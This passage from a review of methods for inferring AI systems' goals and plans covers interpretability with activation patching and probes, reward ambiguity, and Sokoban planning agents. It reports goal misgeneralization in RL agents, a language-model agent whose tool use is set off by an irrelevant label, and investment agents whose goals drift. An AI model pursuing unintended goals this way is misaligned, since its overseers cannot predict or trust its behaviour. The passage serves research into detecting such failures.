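│  └─ 10
└─ 12
   └─ 9
```

The correct output is 7, 5, 1. Working backwards is easier than working forwards from 3, because paths branch going forwards but every node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, notes that finding the forward path therefore requires finding the backward path and then reversing it.

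The network of Brinkmann and colleagues has six layers with one attention head each. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It has to choose each node without writing any intermediate steps, so the backward search must happen in its activations. In the example, it would choose the first node like this:

1. Layer 1 stores each connection in one place, so that the position of node 1 also holds its parent, 5. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its answer.
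2. Layer 2 looks up the parent of 1 and adds 5 to the last position.
3. Layer 3 looks up the parent of 5 and adds 7.
4. Layer 4 reaches 3, the current node, so the next step is 7.

Probe results supported the first step. After layer 1, a linear probe could read a whole connection from the position of its lower node with an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The score for reading the goal at the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

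To test the climb itself, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Layer 3's contribution, for example, should depend only on which node is two steps above the goal. They could therefore replace it with layer 3's contribution from a different tree that has the same node in that place. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

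$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

The $L$ terms are the average prediction errors of the network with the replacements, of random guessing, and of the untouched network. A score of 1 means that the replacements did not increase the error. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five steps, the most that the five layers after the first can climb.

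On longer paths, the first four heads still behaved as described, but the account failed in the last two layers, where replacing the heads' outputs made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Brinkmann and colleagues found two further mechanisms.

In one, the network uses commas and other positions that hold no needed information as working memory. At each of these positions it climbs from some other node, and it later joins the resulting path pieces to the one that ends at the goal. A probe read these pieces with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing them had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

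The researchers call the starting nodes of these pieces subgoals, but the network selects them before it has read the goal, mainly by position in the prompt. At position 36, for instance, the piece usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. The pieces help the network reach distant goals, but a tree with an arrow from the goal to each subgoal would be wrong, because the arrow would mean that the network chose the subgoal for the sake of the goal.

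The other mechanism does not use the goal. The last two heads favour children of the current node that are not leaves. This is a good guess when the goal is far away, since the next step can't be a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing without scrubbing the relevant contributions of these two heads, and recovered most of the network's performance at all path lengths. This is weaker support than the original result, because they exempted the parts that had failed.

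The backward-chaining diagram is therefore faithful for short paths but only partly faithful for long ones, and the network's nearly perfect accuracy does not reveal the difference. The evidence is also limited to one trained network and to prompts that list the connections from the leaves upwards, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

The causal evidence above comes from replacing activations, which can mislead even when the investigator makes no mistake. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network that copies its input, $x$, to its output. Its three internal units hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries the signal. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning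 that it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from a run on 5. We can copy only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction, instead of a whole unit. Researchers often do this in language models.

| What we patch | Units afterwards | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
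| Direction "first plus second" | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction "first minus second" | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |

The direction "first plus second" passes the test as well as the third unit does. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which then changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. Earlier work had shown that certain heads send later heads a signal about which name came first, and that the layer 8 MLP between them contributes very little. The researchers still looked for the signal in that MLP, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. Patching the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching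 the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output should have made no difference, but it shrank the reduction to 13.5%.

They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The direction learned there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After the same kind of removal, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Further experiments on the mechanism supported this direction, so they regard it as faithful.

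The tiny network is harder to interpret than the table suggests. Makelov and colleagues note that if we rotate the axes, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a real network, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, so they think the distinction between the two directions is meaningful there. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of the GPT-2 result.

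Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general account, proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. In the table, +4, +4 and −4 add up to +4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. This can happen whether or not the part isolates the right concept, and a method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such parts.

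One check used the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model judging film reviews, copying only a single learned direction had three times that effect. Changing only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole input instead of maximizing the effect, brought the learned directions' effects close to those of the whole input across fourteen models.

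A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence. This applies even to the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Patching it reduced the preference by 17 points more than patching the whole residual stream, which reduced it by 123.6%. The excess doesn't show that the direction is wrong, but it shouldn't count in its favour.

### Real causes that an ablation misses

Interventions can also make a real cause look unimportant, because some components contribute only when another one fails. Suppose head A normally adds 4 points to the score of the right answer and head B adds none, but B adds 3 points when A's contribution is missing (these numbers are invented). If we ablate A, the score falls by only 1, so A seems to matter little. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect and, according to Makelov and colleagues, showed that such backups in large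 language models can hide real causes when investigators patch whole components. One remedy is to hold the later components, including B, at their ordinary values during the ablation, so that the score falls by the full 4.

Holding B fixed doesn't help when two components are both active and each is sufficient. If an agent stores "fetch the key" in two places and either copy is enough, removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing one component at a time would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the agent has no stored subgoal. To detect the subgoal, we have to remove both copies at once.

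The network that Tomaszewski built includes redundant pairs of this kind. Across 30 random initialisations, increasing the number of pairs disturbed together from 4 to 56 reduced the average error in predicting untried interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with network size. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and even testing all of them would miss a subgoal stored in three places.

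### Activations the network never meets

A patch combines activations from two runs and may create a combination that no input produces. In the tiny network, the second unit is 0 on every input, but the patch set it to 2. The result shows how the network responds to that value, but it doesn't explain any of the network's ordinary outputs.

This has more opportunities to happen in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along learned directions could have significant effects at places where copying the whole state had none. Much of the effect came through attention, because the patched state could make later heads attend to a position in a way that copying the whole state did not. An investigator who used the learned direction to place nodes in a diagram would include a node that the ordinary computation gives no reason to include.

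Ablation raises the same problem because something has to replace the missing activation. Investigators can use zero, but the component may never take that value. They can instead use the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another randomly chosen input. The choice can change which components seem to matter. On InterpBench, replacing components with their averages affected the output only if the components were part of the intended algorithm, but setting components to zero made some components outside the algorithm seem to matter too. This is probably because the training method stops those components from varying in ways that affect the output, but lets them add a constant amount. Setting them to zero removes that constant, while using their average preserves it. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider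 zero ablation unreliable.

Miller and colleagues (2024) showed more generally that faithfulness scores for circuits are sensitive to the ablation method, which, as Asiaee notes, makes different studies hard to compare. Scores also depend on the strength of the intervention. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. One version kept the 256 units, out of 512, whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. In a related test, three ways of measuring disagreement gave similar results for mild swaps, but at 50% one gave a fidelity of 0.674 and another 0.578. Readers can't tell from a score under mild swaps alone whether the diagram would remain faithful under severe ones.

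### Controls, sample sizes and repeated looks

A common control is to repeat the experiment with random directions, but in patching this control is easy to pass. The addition rule of Tanyel and Ayvaz implies that patching a random direction has, on average, the effect of patching the whole state divided by the number of dimensions, which is 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Almost any learned direction, even an illusory one, will have a larger effect. Random pushes of the same length as the learned push are a fairer comparison, but they still don't involve any training.

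A stronger control runs the whole procedure on data with the relevant link broken. Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that each was paired with the wrong intervention, then retrained the predictor. Its average error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740. For a learned direction, the equivalent control would be to train it on shuffled labels. If its patches then work almost as well on new inputs, the effect comes mostly from the search rather than the supposed subgoal.

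Investigators also have to decide what counts as one observation. If someone tries 50 patches on each of 20 prompts, they get 1,000 measurements, but patches on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the experiment is only about as informative as 39 independent measurements. To estimate the margin of error by resampling, the investigator should draw whole prompts at random, keeping all the patches for each. Similarly, the 100 pairs in Tanyel and Ayvaz's film-review test are 50 pairs used in both directions, so the two directions should be kept together. Treating related measurements as independent does the most damage in small samples, like those of the rhyming experiments discussed later.

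The right unit of observation also depends on the claim. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored pieces of path in ten runs of 1,000 samples each, and the resulting intervals apply only to the one trained network they studied. Showing that transformers usually solve the task this way would require training many networks and counting each as one observation.

Repeated looks at the data are another problem, because the earlier margin of error holds only for a number of swaps fixed in advance. An investigator who checks after every 100 swaps, and stops as soon as the result looks good, gets many chances to be fooled. Asiaee proposes intervals that remain valid however often one looks. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving less to later ones:

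$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad \text{margin after } n \text{ swaps} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.05, and the shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. Splitting $\delta$ this way widens the interval. For the invented maze agent that matched 92 of 100 swaps, the margin grows from 0.136 to about 0.259, so the true score could be as low as 0.66.

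A second version makes narrower intervals by treating the evaluation as a series of bets. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The investigator can therefore rule out a value once the gambler betting against it has made that much. For example, a gambler who bets against a true average of 0.5 might gain 25% with every match, and 14 matches in a row would rule it out.

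The betting method saves many trials when results vary little. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names, by restoring their activations in a run on a corrupted prompt. The largest circuit restored an average of 97.2% of the normal behaviour. Betting needed 102 trials to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. But the three-head circuit restored 96.4%, so high scores did little to distinguish a small circuit from a much larger one.

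Asiaee also lets the investigator concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that they still estimate the original average. In a small comparison, this needed more trials than ordinary random sampling. Showing that a poor simplification was below 70% fidelity took a median of 118 trials with sampling guided by past failures and 88 with random sampling. Showing that a better one was above 90% took 3,800 and 1,217 trials, respectively.

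Testing many candidates requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide the permitted error equally among them, which leaves about 0.00035 for each of 144 heads. Asiaee acknowledges that precision doesn't help if the intervention measures the wrong thing. For example, enough trials would give a very narrow interval around the 46.7% for the direction in GPT-2's MLP, even though that direction is illusory.

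## Behavioural evidence: inferring goals from what a system does in changed situations

An investigator who can't see or edit a system's activations has to infer its goal from what it does. The usual method, called inverse planning, is to assume that the system chooses actions that serve its goal fairly well and look for the goal that best explains them.

### From actions back to goals

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a key three steps to the west and a treasure three steps to the east. We assume that it usually steps towards its goal but sometimes makes a mistake, so that a step becomes less likely the further from the goal it would leave the agent:

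$$P(\text{step} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the goal after the step, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, an agent seeking the key steps west with probability 0.88, and an agent seeking the treasure steps west with probability 0.12. If we initially consider the two goals equally likely, one step west raises the probability that the goal is the key to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

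Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, applied this rule to simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, using each pedestrian's past destinations as the starting probabilities. The inferred destination was correct 34.8% of the time after half the walk and 93.1% of the time at the end. The rule suits these pedestrians because they take nearly the shortest route. But in the corridor, an agent might walk west only because it can't see the treasure, and we would still infer from the rule that it prefers the key. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a system can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred goal is wrong.

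Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single destinations to reward functions, which assign a number to everything that can happen. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search to find one that explains an expert's recorded actions. People can read and check the code, but the reward function may not be the one that guided the expert.

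### Different rewards, same actions

Take the agent that fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a treasure. Suppose each stage takes one action, and reward loses 10% of its value with each action of delay. These two invented reward functions make exactly the same actions best:

| Event | Treasure reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.45 |
| Open the door | 0 | 0.40 |
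| Take the treasure | 1 | 0 |
| Wait while holding the key | 0 | −0.05 |
| Wait by the open door | 0 | −0.10 |

The whole trip is worth 0.81 under both rewards: 0.9² × 1 under the treasure reward and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.40 under the milestone reward. The milestone reward gives nothing for the treasure itself, and the agent takes it only to avoid the penalty for waiting.

The milestone reward comes from the treasure reward by a standard formula, potential shaping:

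$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$R(s, s')$ is the reward for going from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ can be any number for each situation, as long as it is 0 once the task is over. Here $\Phi$ is 0 at the start, 0.5 with the key and 1 with the door open. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which actions are best, whatever the environment. We therefore can't tell these two rewards apart by changing the maze, even though one suggests a tree with the treasure at the top and the other suggests that the key and the door are goals in themselves.

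Testing the agent in a different maze can resolve other ambiguities. For example, a reward of 1 for the treasure plus 0.3 for the key also produces the same actions in the ordinary maze as a reward for the treasure alone. The actions differ in a maze with no door, where the treasure is one step east of the agent and the key is one step west. Under the combined reward, going straight to the treasure is worth 1, but going to the key first is worth 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. An agent with the combined reward therefore makes this detour, but an agent rewarded only for the treasure doesn't.

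Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, how much ambiguity about an agent's reward remains even with unlimited data. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions best. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more reward, but this helps only if its mistakes follow the formula assumed when inferring the reward. Recorded behaviour also provides very little information about the reward in situations the agent never visits.

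They also show that an inferred reward may be useless in a new environment. If an agent can't pass through a wall in a maze, the data don't limit what the reward for passing through it might be. If a doorway then replaces the wall, the inferred reward for using it could be anything. The result assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads, but it applies to a wide range of data. Recordings from several different mazes can help, but more recordings from the same maze don't.

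The problem also arises with language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning to recover reward functions that separate toxic from non-toxic text, and finds that several distinct reward functions fit similar behaviour. The paper treats this as a strength because the different functions offer several plausible interpretations. But these interpretations are only hypotheses about what the network computes, and they still need testing.

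### Moving the coin

Researchers can tell candidate goals apart by finding situations in which those goals would lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels with this property "distinguishing".

The best-known tests are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In one, the researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent trying to get the coin would behave the same way as one trying to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a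 new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

The coin still influenced the agent somewhat, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

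"Go to the end" was ambiguous, because it could mean moving right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "move right". But the network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. A diagram with one goal for the whole network would therefore misdescribe at least one of its parts.

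Their keys-and-chests experiment is closer to a goal tree. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying. The obvious tree, with collecting keys as a subgoal of opening chests, fits the training behaviour but gets the link between the two wrong. The test doesn't show what replaced that link, which could be a goal of collecting keys or just a habit of moving towards them.

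Brown and Young (2026) did this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then trained most of them again with another target. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair.

For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score based on three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, where guessing would be right about half the time. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so an agent's latest training target is not a reliable guide to its goal. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an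 agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the original line's colour rather than its shape. We therefore can't assume that a preference found in one network will carry over to another.

### The same test on language-model agents

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for code. Every factual question came with an irrelevant label that looked like a reference to a web index.

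The researchers then added the label to maths problems. On a set of simple problems that the agent had not trained on, it searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the label and 0.9% without it. For an agent trained without the label, the difference was 1.4 percentage points. The first agent's accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so anyone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the change. From the training runs, one might infer a tree in which the agent searches because it needs a fact, but the label alone could also trigger a search.

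Adding labels that suggested Python to the maths problems in training had no comparable effect on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent learned to answer factual questions well but made little progress in maths. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two tasks. The label's content also matters. When they added Python-like labels to the factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

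Arghal and colleagues ran another test of this kind with their doorless grids. They also compared their agent with a shortest-path planner on 300 ordinary grids of different sizes and wall densities. Such a comparison measures how well the agent pursues the goal in its instructions, but the unnecessary trips to the key were revealed only by the doorless grids.

An agent's goal may also change during a run. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, looked at language-model agents that managed investments and whose goals switched partway through. At the end, some agents stated a goal that combined the assigned one with a competing one, such as balancing profits against low emissions. A single reward inferred from the whole run might not describe any part of it well.

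### Editing inferred beliefs and desires

Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. Someone who walks past a favourite café may not want coffee, or may think the café is closed. Doering and colleagues trained a network to estimate, from a simulated pedestrian's earlier walks, how much the pedestrian likes each of 24 places and which of them the pedestrian believes are open. The network then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current walk so far.

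Halfway through a walk, the researchers edited the network's estimate of the pedestrian's desires or beliefs and recorded its new prediction. Separately, they made the same change to the simulated pedestrian and let the simulator choose a new destination. The table gives the range of agreement over several test conditions:

| Edit | Same destination | Simulator's choice in network's top five |
|---|---|---|
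| Desires | 9.0–21.5% | 33.4–47.2% |
| Beliefs | 6.4–8.9% | 34.7–37.2% |
| Random guess among 24 places | 4.2% | 20.8% |

The network clearly does better than random guessing on the top-five measure, but its exact predictions after belief edits are only slightly better. Doering and colleagues also compared the top-five results with a baseline that shuffles the simulator's destinations. The network beat this baseline in every condition (adjusted p ≤ 0.0016), but they don't report the baseline's score, so we can't tell by how much.

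Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Each category contains only four places, so a predictor given the pedestrian's new category could guess the destination correctly at least 25% of the time and always include it in its top five. The network may do worse partly because its input still includes the first half of a walk towards the old destination.

Doering and colleagues claim only that the edits have broadly consistent effects in a controlled setting, and these figures support that claim. Because the network learned from correct labels for beliefs and desires, the study doesn't show that anyone could recover them from behaviour alone. The simulated pedestrians were also designed to have beliefs and desires, whereas it is an open question whether a real neural network has anything like them.

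### Is it enough to predict behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that, roughly, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it does. On this view, we should judge a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, and there is no further fact about whether the system really has it. Brown and Young's results fit this view, since their 24 scores per agent predicted most of the agent's choices without using the network's activations. The difference between the treasure and milestone rewards is also unimportant on this view, because no behaviour could depend on it.

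*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns a similar idea into a measure. For each level of success at a goal, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level. An agent's score depends on how well the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts what the agent does, so even a clumsy agent can count as goal-directed.

A goal can predict behaviour well until conditions change. "Get the coin" fitted the CoinRun agent throughout training, and "go to the wall" still fitted after the coin moved. "Move right" has fitted the tests so far, but another change to the levels could prove it wrong too. A supporter of Dennett's view can fairly reply that these were bad predictions, and that the right goal would hold in every situation. But nobody can test every situation, and knowing the mechanism would help us work out which untested ones matter.

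A model can also predict well while leaving out a real cause. When Doering and colleagues removed the part of their network that estimates beliefs, its accuracy in predicting the pedestrians' destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full network's. Yet they had programmed the simulator so that beliefs affected where the pedestrians went. Accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that a diagram without beliefs was missing a cause.

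Comparing a goal with other explanations helps, but the result depends on which explanations we include. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a "device", a simple rule that reacts to the square in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's former location, but only 0.07 for paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route. The researchers scripted all these paths, so they were testing the measure, not a trained network. The reflex agent from the key maze would probably count as an agent under this measure, because its rules use the whole map and the devices use only one square.

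*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from either behaviour or a network's internal states. That may be true of the general label, but narrower questions have objective answers, such as whether an agent fetches a key when there is no door. An agent that leaves the key alone might still be following a reflex that checks for a door first, rather than working backwards from the treasure. To find out, we would have to edit the plan inside the network, if there is one.

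## Game-playing networks: plans read from activations and then edited

The most detailed evidence of plans inside neural networks comes from agents that play Sokoban. The player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a single push, such as one into a corner, can make the level impossible to solve. A good player has to work out where a push will lead before making it.

Most of this research uses a type of agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers (channels) for each square, and carries information over to the next move. The agent learns from rewards alone and is "model-free", which means it has no built-in way to predict how the board will change and no built-in search procedure.

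The Sokoban agent nevertheless plays as though it were planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push. The plan read by their probes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent probably gains computing time by walking. But a set of reflexes that takes several passes to settle on a move could benefit from extra time too, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that there is a plan.

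### Forming, evaluating and following a plan

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They checked each condition separately.

The researchers guessed that if the agent forms plans, it stores them square by square, using two concepts. The first is the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square, which gives the arrows described earlier. The second is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value is known only when the level is over, so the researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels and labelled the squares afterwards.

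The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question and had 160 weights, so they had little capacity to compute a route themselves. Adding the surrounding squares to the input barely improved the probes trained on activations, but it substantially improved the baseline probes trained on the raw board. This suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square concerned.

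The researchers then drew the decoded arrows after successive passes through the network. In their examples, paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Some paths ran into an obstacle and were replaced by longer ones, and sometimes a box's path switched to a different target. These changes look like plan evaluation, but these are selected examples, and an inaccurate prediction that gradually improves might produce similar pictures.

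A more systematic test held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels. Over the 15 extra passes, the decoded arrows became better predictions of what the agent eventually did. We would expect this if the agent were searching further ahead, but also if it were improving a single plan without comparing it with others.

### Sending the agent the long way round

In the last part of the test, Bush and colleagues steered the agent by adding the probe's weights for a chosen value to the activations at a square. Adding the weights for "never", for example, should make the agent's plan avoid that square.

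The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board, where all the boxes and targets were. In others, three boxes were next to targets and the agent had to push a fourth one further. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added "never" along that route at every step, and an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random probes with weights scaled to a similar size.

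| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long route. Their success rates also varied greatly. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, more than their average. The difference between trained and random probes is therefore more informative than the success rate alone. For the box's route, this difference grows from about 25 points in layer 1 to about 76 in layer 3.

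The 200 levels in each set are also not all independent, because they consist of 25 designs in eight orientations. Even so, the difference for the agent's route is large in every layer, and the edits produced a complete alternative solution rather than a single odd move. This is good evidence that the network causally uses the decoded directions in these levels.

Bush and colleagues also found that the two concepts became easier to decode at around the stage of training when extra thinking time began to help the agent. Across versions of the agent saved every million steps over the first 50 million, ease of decoding correlated strongly with the benefit from extra thinking time. This is weaker evidence than the edits, since many abilities improve together early in training.

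### Why other edits failed more often

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and tested it on difficult, randomly generated levels. Their probes for the direction of boxes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Probes for the agent's direction scored 72.3%. But when the researchers edited the activations, only the box directions had a strong effect:

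| Representation edited | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box is next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case effect counts a position as a success if at least one of the edits tried there works. Suppose the agent is about to push a box right, and the researchers try to make it push the box up, down and left instead. If only the edit for "left" works, the average effect is one in three, but the best-case effect counts the position as a full success, provided that pushing left doesn't get the box stuck in an obvious way.

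They introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would ruin the level, which is reasonable for a planner and shouldn't count against the probe. However, at least one of three attempts will succeed more often than a single attempt, whatever the reason for the failures. If each edit to a box's direction succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time. The same calculation gives about 20% for the agent's direction, almost exactly the reported figure. The best-case results therefore don't show how many edits failed because they would have ruined the level.

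The agent also tended to abandon plans the researchers imposed on it. They could lock it into one of two equally good routes, but if they stopped editing while it was on a bad route, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. The researchers suggest this may be because they edited only the square where the box or agent currently was, so the rest of the grid still held the original plan.

These results differ from those of Bush and colleagues, especially for the agent's direction, where Bush and colleagues report success rates above 90% and Taufeeque and colleagues report 7.1%. However, the two experiments tested different kinds of edit. Bush and colleagues blocked the short route at every step, so the agent had no opportunity to return to it, and they used levels with an obvious alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual moves on hard levels, where many alternatives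 would have been mistakes.

The low figure for the agent's direction has another likely cause. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that representations of the agent's own movement matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and that their tests also included steps when it was. In the handcrafted levels, the agent was walking to another part of the board, so its own movement did matter.

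The two results are therefore compatible, but those from the handcrafted levels are more favourable. They show that the agent will carry out a different plan if someone keeps that plan in place. On ordinary hard levels, changing one part of the plan often isn't enough, and the agent can repair the plan.

### From probes to the network's weights

The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues explains where the plan is and how the network builds it. They examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network, 32 in each layer, and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. They call these path channels and identified 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions.

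Some path channels mainly represent moves within the next ten steps, while others represent moves further in the future. This is useful when two boxes have to pass over the same square in different directions. The network can keep the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is finished, then transfer it to a short-term channel.

The researchers could also explain how paths grow, by looking at the network's kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how activations at one square affect those at nearby squares on the next pass. The same kernels apply across the whole board. In this simplified, invented row, a box on square 1 has to reach a target on square 6:

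```
square               1     2     3     4     5     6
                    box                           target
box-right, start     1     0     0     0     1     0
one pass later       1     1     0     1     1     0
two passes later     1     1     1     1     1     0
```

The network first activates the square with the box and the square next to the target. A forward kernel then extends the path right from the box, and a backward kernel extends it left from the target, until the two parts meet. Square 6 stays at zero because a negative signal from the target stops the path there. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they have smaller weights, so the network tends to extend paths in a straight line when it can.

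Walls also produce negative activations, which the kernels spread back along a blocked path. This erases the path and allows another one to grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network tried to plan a route through the wall. They then repeated the edit in cases from 512 levels where a path had faded next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also contain negative activations for other reasons, which may partly explain the difference.

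If two routes compete for the same box, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active. In 2024, they had found no evidence that the agent evaluated plans by comparing their predicted values, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The later results show that the agent rejects blocked routes and chooses between competing ones, though it may not calculate the reward for each.

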